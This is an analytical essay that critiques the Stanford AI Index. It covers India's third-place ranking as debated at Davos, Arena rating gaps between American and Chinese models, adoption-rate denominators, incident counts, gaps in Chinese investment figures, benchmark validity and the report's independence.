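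Maslej's reason explains why people wanted a ranking, but the earlier objection still applied, because choosing weights was just as subjective in 2024 as before. Adjustable weights help a careful user, but most people who hear that a country is third will never open the tool. They may not hear the word "vibrancy" either. Stanford's own headline used the word "power", and NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* presented the 2025 results as a ranking of competitiveness.

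### India's third place at Davos

The ranking came up on January 20, 2026, in a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), presented the fund's AI Preparedness Index. She sorted countries into those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen and those that wonder what is happening, according to Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026).

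The moderator, Ian Bremmer of the consultancy Eurasia Group, then placed India in a "second grouping" of AI powers. India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, objected that he didn't know the IMF's criteria, but that "Stanford places India at 3rd in the world for AI preparedness" (NDTV, 2026). The Free Press Journal (2026) attributed the "second grouping" remark to Georgieva. She said afterwards that the moderator had been speculating, and that the IMF saw India as one of the major forces in developing AI.

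Vaishnaw gave the correct rank but mistakenly described it as a measure of preparedness, which is what the IMF tries to measure. The IMF's methodological note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, explains that the index covers readiness to adopt AI rather than leadership in inventing it. The index averages scores for digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation in 174 countries, using data such as internet access, tariffs and the reliability of the post.

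Stanford's tool relies much more on papers, patents, models and investment, so a country could rank third for vibrancy and much lower for preparedness without either index being wrong. The team wanted to include the share of businesses using AI, but left it out because the available surveys covered too few countries.

The IMF note also advises against using its index for rankings, because several indicators are based on people's perceptions. Georgieva, however, said on a World Economic Forum podcast that the index "ranks countries".

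The scores put the third place in a different light. Those published in Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* (2025) were:

| Rank for 2024 | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 78.60 |
| 2 | China | 36.95 |
| 3 | India | 21.59 |
| 4 | South Korea | 17.24 |
| 5 | United Kingdom | 16.64 |

India was 57 points behind the United States and five points ahead of the United Kingdom. A country that came last on every indicator would score zero even if it had some AI, so the scores don't show that India has about a quarter of America's AI strength. But the gaps do support Bremmer's description. In the methods paper, the Index team had already grouped countries in a similar way using the rankings from 2017 to 2023, with the United States and China in a top tier and the United Kingdom and India in a middle tier.

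Vaishnaw also made a better argument on the panel. He said that the returns on AI don't come from building the largest models, and that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters can handle nearly 95% of real-world uses. This is a claim about adoption, and the Vibrancy Tool has little data to support or refute it.

### Did India really climb four places?

Indian newspapers reported that India had risen from seventh place in 2023 to third in 2024. Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025) also reported that the United Kingdom had risen from sixth to fifth. The methods paper published in 2024, however, ranked India fourth and the United Kingdom third for 2023.

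Stanford had probably recalculated these ranks, since they are for the same year. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes release notes that mention "refined indicator coverage" and a "streamlined indicator set". The Daily Excelsior listed seven pillars for the tool, including a new one for talent, while the older version had eight.

If Stanford applied the new method to both years, India's reported rise from seventh to third is a fair comparison. Someone who had kept the older ranking would instead see India rise from fourth to third while its score fell from 25.54 to 21.59. That comparison mixes two methods, so the fall in the score is not reliable evidence about India. A government that wants to credit its policies for the reported rise should first find out which indicators improved and whether India would also have climbed under the old set.

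### Citation and influence

Stanford HAI says that policymakers use the Index, and it presents the Vibrancy Tool's indicators as a guide for policy decisions. The Index is widely read. Its 2025 report had drawn 467,851 website views and 114,497 downloads by September of that year, according to Stanford HAI (2025). The institute also trains American and foreign officials, but neither the training nor the readership shows what officials did with the Index's figures.

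The South Korean and Indian cases are better documented, and in both, officials used the Index to support a policy they already had. Vaishnaw was defending India's existing approach to AI. South Korea's science ministry took the eight models as a sign that the world recognised South Korean AI, but its foundation model project had been running since the previous year. The best-documented influence was the ministry's influence on the Index, which Stanford changed at the ministry's request.

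The figures may have influenced one decision, in South Korea, but the link is not established. The country had no notable models in the 2024 edition, which the press treated as a humiliation, and in 2025 the government was promoting a project to build such models. The Asia Business Daily mentioned both the count of zero and the project in its article on the revision, but did not connect them. The government had other possible reasons to want its own models, including the race between the United States and China.

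A figure quoted in a national strategy, a hearing or an official report would also be only limited evidence of influence, because officials often look for figures after they have chosen a policy. To show influence, a researcher would need something like a budget paper that gives the count as a reason for spending, or drafts showing that a policy changed when the figure became available. Tying each measurement to a named policy need, as Whittlestone and Clark advise, would make such evidence easier to find.

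## Checking an indicator before relying on it

Most people who quote the AI Index know it through a few headline figures. Several of the 2026 figures are easy to misread, but readers can usually check them with simple arithmetic and by looking at what the source counted.

### Scale: a lead of 2.7%

The 2026 report says that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) gives the underlying ratings, which come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

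Arena ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so for a lead of *d* points:

chance that the leader wins a vote = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With *d* = 39, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.80), or about 56%, ignoring ties. In 100 comparisons, people would prefer Claude about 56 times and Dola-Seed about 44 times.

Claude's 39-point lead corresponds to a predicted 56% of votes, but the 2.7% has no such meaning because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 to every rating without changing any prediction. Claude's lead would then be 39 divided by 2,464, or 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 instead, the lead would be 8.4%. The chapter also gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and best open-weight models as both 3.3% and 3.4%, because it divides by the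 higher rating in one case and the lower in the other.

The press mostly repeated the 2.7% figure. The Next Web (2026) compared it with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on other benchmarks in May 2023, although the units differ. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) compared figures in the same unit. In May 2023, the top American model had more than 1,300 points on Arena and the top Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With a gap that size, the leader wins at least 85% of votes.

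The gap had therefore shrunk greatly by February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of the top American model. But the American lead was larger in March 2026 than a year earlier, which weakens the claim that the gap has closed.

Subtracting the lowest score from the highest reveals another mistake. *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts six companies within 25 points of each other. Their scores run from Anthropic's 1,503 to DeepSeek's 1,424, a gap of 79 points, at which Anthropic would win about 61% of votes against DeepSeek. The claim seems to come from an early wording of the report. Stanford's current text correctly puts the number at four, since Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI are within 22 points of each other. The list of six also omits ByteDance, whose model rated higher than Alibaba's.

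Arena has another weakness, which Stanford HAI acknowledges, citing a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues. They argued that developers can test or swap versions of a model outside the public record, and showed that training on extra Arena-style data raises scores on tests derived from Arena. Some of a model's rating may therefore reflect adaptation to Arena.

### Other estimates of the American lead

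Measuring how far Chinese models lag American ones in months avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero. Researchers find the date when an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model and count the months since. Adding 1,000 to every score would not change the lag.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. By that measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American. At least outside Arena, this contradicts the AI Index's statement that American and Chinese models have repeatedly traded the lead.

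The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, the model looked equal to American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests, it performed like the older GPT-5. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which matters because an American agency might have an interest in finding an American lead. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a lag of about six months, matching the Chinese model released in June to GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

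Then Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on July 16. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it finished above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking, and the estimates scattered:

- Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline.
- Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested three to five months, down from a debated six to nine.
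- *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* noted that the model's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.
- scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted the benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

The choice of task matters as much as the choice of scale. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, while the best American models completed 28.5. An official worried about cyberattacks should use that result and ignore the Arena rating.

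In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence in reporting a gap of about 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. This figure comes from a different benchmark, LiveBench, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) explains. Setting it beside the Index's 2.7% for March therefore does not show that the gap held steady for seven months. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. LiveBench scores have a real zero, so a percentage difference between them is meaningful, but its size depends on whether one compares scores or errors. DeepSeek fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic 16.6, so the same result could be reported as 14% more errors for DeepSeek.

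### Denominators: three kinds of adoption

Stanford HAI reports AI adoption rates for different groups: 88% of organisations, 53% of the population for generative AI, and 28.3% in the United States, which ranks 24th in the world.

The 88% is the share of organisations in McKinsey's survey that use AI in some form. It is a poor measure of how much of their work AI does. The same report puts the use of AI agents in single-digit percentages in nearly every business function.

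McKinsey's sample also leans towards large companies, which can change the result a great deal. In a hypothetical economy of 100 firms, ten large firms employ 60% of the workers and 90 small firms of equal size employ the rest. If all ten large firms and nine of the small ones use AI, the adoption rate is 19% when a survey counts firms and 64% when it counts workers at firms that use AI.

Official surveys include many more small firms than McKinsey's and report much lower rates of AI use. In mid-2025 the US Census Bureau's business survey found that roughly one firm in ten used AI to produce goods or services. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, put the 2025 figure at about 20% of businesses with at least ten employees. These surveys also ask narrower questions than McKinsey does, so sample size and company size explain only part of the difference. The official rates are a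 better guide for a law that would affect every business, while McKinsey's is more useful for following large companies.

The other two figures cannot both be correct if they measure the same thing. UNU reads the 53% as global adoption. But if the United States is 24th at 28.3%, only 23 countries have a higher rate. Even if all 23 had the 64% rate that the report gives for the United Arab Emirates, and every other country matched the United States, those 23 would need about 69% of the world's people for the average to reach 53%. According to the report, adoption rises with income, and rich countries have a far smaller share of the world's population than that.

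The 28.3% figure for the United States matches an estimate by Microsoft, which infers generative AI use among working-age people largely from activity on its own products. Microsoft's worldwide estimate was about one person in six. The 53% may come from surveys that ask American adults whether they have used generative AI, since reports on such surveys also compare its spread with that of the PC and the internet. If so, the report contains two adoption rates for the United States, one nearly double the other.

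### Detection: the rise in recorded incidents

The rise in documented AI incidents, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, is an increase of 55%. The Index has taken its counts from the AI Incident Database, a public archive. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm involving an AI system, usually a news story. Editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports of the same event into one incident. The count is therefore a product of two things:

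recorded incidents = harmful events × share of them that reach the database

The database's two annual counts are consistent with three possibilities. If the database caught the same share of harmful events in both years, harmful events rose by 55%. If the share it caught rose from 2% to 3.1%, harmful events did not increase. If harmful events doubled, the database caught a smaller share than the year before.

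The share is likely to change. Journalists write more about AI when the public is interested in it, and volunteers submit more when they know that the archive exists. The share can also fall when some harms become so common that they stop being news. A fake celebrity advert might have made headlines a few years ago and gone unreported in 2025. Harm inside a company, or in a country with little press coverage, may never appear in the archive.

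The database also counts every incident equally, whether it involved an embarrassing chatbot reply or a death. Stanford HAI is careful to call the incidents "documented", but in its headline it describes them as "rising sharply", and readers will naturally take that to mean that harm is rising sharply.

Data on self-driving cars are better than data on chatbots and image generators. American regulators require companies to report crashes, so detection depends much less on the press. Usage is also known. Stanford HAI reports, for example, that Waymo was making about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025. A researcher can divide crashes by trips or miles and track the rate. Chatbots and image generators have no comparable reporting requirement and no agreed unit of use.

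### Coverage: private investment in China

The Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but notes that these figures leave out Chinese government guidance funds. UNU included this caveat in its summary, while Rogelberg gave the ratio of 23 to one without it.

A reader can estimate how much the missing money could matter without knowing its exact size. If Chinese state funds put in about $16 billion that year, the ratio would fall from 23 to ten. At $45 billion, it would fall to five. To match the American total, they would have needed to put in almost $274 billion. It is therefore fairly safe to say that America invests more, but not that it invests 23 times as much.

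The gap in coverage matters because the Chinese state is deliberately involved. A November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded that China's distribution of open-weight models is a strategy "backed by state policy and capital". The committee was arguing for an American response, but on this point it agrees with the Index.

A fair comparison would include public money on the American side too. According to UNU, the Index found about $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, which is small compared with one year of private investment. A count limited to private investment would also normally leave out money raised on stock markets, such as what Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, raised when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

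### Validity: bad questions and full marks

A benchmark score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Stanford HAI reports that a review by Truong and colleagues (2025) of nine widely used benchmarks found that the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A question might be invalid because the answer key is wrong or because its wording allows several answers.

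The 42% figure for GSM8K may not be the share of all its questions that are invalid. Truong and colleagues used statistics to flag suspicious questions and then had experts review them. The Index's chart labels its axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turned out to be bad. On that reading, the experts found 21 bad questions among the 50 most suspicious, so at least 1.6% of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set are invalid. But that reading doesn't fully fit the chart either, because some bars, such as 9% and 23%, don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 50. It is worth checking the original paper before repeating that 42% of GSM8K is invalid.

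Even a modest error rate in an answer key matters near the top of the scale. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%. A model that scores 98% may have seen the key during training. Scores of 94% and 96% are therefore very weak evidence of which model is better.

Saturation, where models score too high for a test to distinguish them, also distorts trends. Scores level off near 100%, so progress can appear to slow even if models are improving as fast as before. Saturation can also make a gap between models appear to have closed. In CAISI's April tests, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%.

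The Index itself reports that tests meant to last for years are saturated within months, that training data sometimes contains test questions, and that independent testers have found lower scores than developers reported. Its headline on coding is still easy to misread. Performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose "from 60% to near 100%" in a year, but those are percentages of the human baseline. The same chapter gives raw scores of about 76% and 77% for two leading models of late 2025, so both models still failed almost a quarter of the tasks.

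### Whether the Index tracks progress at all

Technology writer Jeffrey Funk and economist Gary Smith raised a more basic objection in Mind Matters in March 2020. Their article, *Stanford's AI Index Report*, called the Index a "well-intentioned hodgepodge" that reported trends related to AI but did not track AI's progress. They compared counting papers and conference attendance to the way investors valued companies during the dot-com bubble, by website visits instead of profits. They wanted evidence on productivity in individual industries.

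The publisher, the Walter Bradley Center, promotes human exceptionalism and is generally sceptical of AI. Some of the article's scepticism looks less convincing now. Funk and Smith presented self-driving cars as an example of hype exceeding success, and quoted a Facebook executive who thought that nobody could afford much larger experiments.

Their point about measurement was a good one and doesn't depend on those forecasts. More papers can mean more progress, more researchers or just more pressure to publish. Later editions have partly met the demand. Stanford HAI now reports studies that found productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, and weaker or negative effects in tasks that need more judgment. Counts of papers, patents and models, which measure activity, still make up much of the report.

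Academic critics have concentrated on the Index's inputs. Singh and colleagues studied Arena, and Truong and colleagues studied faulty questions. Neither group was writing about the Index, but their findings apply to any report that reproduces the scores. The Index deserves some credit for publishing both criticisms, although it still led with the Arena percentage.

### Independence: who pays, supplies and advises

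In the AI Index's introduction, Stanford HAI calls the Index independent and its data "independently sourced", but also warns that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data in the field. Several of the Index's suppliers have such a stake. McKinsey, the source of the 88% figure, sells advice on adopting AI, and its staff who supplied data are listed as contributors to the economy and responsible AI chapters. GitHub and LinkedIn belong to Microsoft, which sells AI products.

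Five of the eighteen steering committee members list a company among their affiliations. Clark's position is the most conspicuous, because a model from his company, Anthropic, ranks first in the 2026 edition's best-known comparison. But he isn't listed as a contributor to any chapter. The contributors listed for technical performance include Juan Carlos Niebles, who is also at Salesforce, and Yoav Shoham, who is also at AI21 Labs. James Manyika of Google contributed to the economy and science chapters. Contributor lists can't show all of a committee member's influence, but on this evidence Clark was less involved with the figures than some of his colleagues.

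The public votes on Arena and anyone can look up the leaderboard, so nobody at Anthropic or Stanford decided who won. The AI Index team had more discretion when it chose Arena over a measure like Epoch AI's and decided that a 39-point gap had "effectively closed". Neither choice obviously favours Anthropic, since both make its lead look small.

A careful reader will also check whether any of the report's donors sell the products it compares, though donors don't necessarily influence findings. The report has a section for "supporting partners", and the web version of Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) asks readers for gifts to sustain "unbiased data".

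The main safeguards are a mostly academic committee and disclosure. An outsider can use the published data to discover that six companies don't fit within 25 points, but the data are much less help in checking the private records of McKinsey and Quid. The best check on figures from those records is a source with different interests, such as a national statistics office for business adoption.
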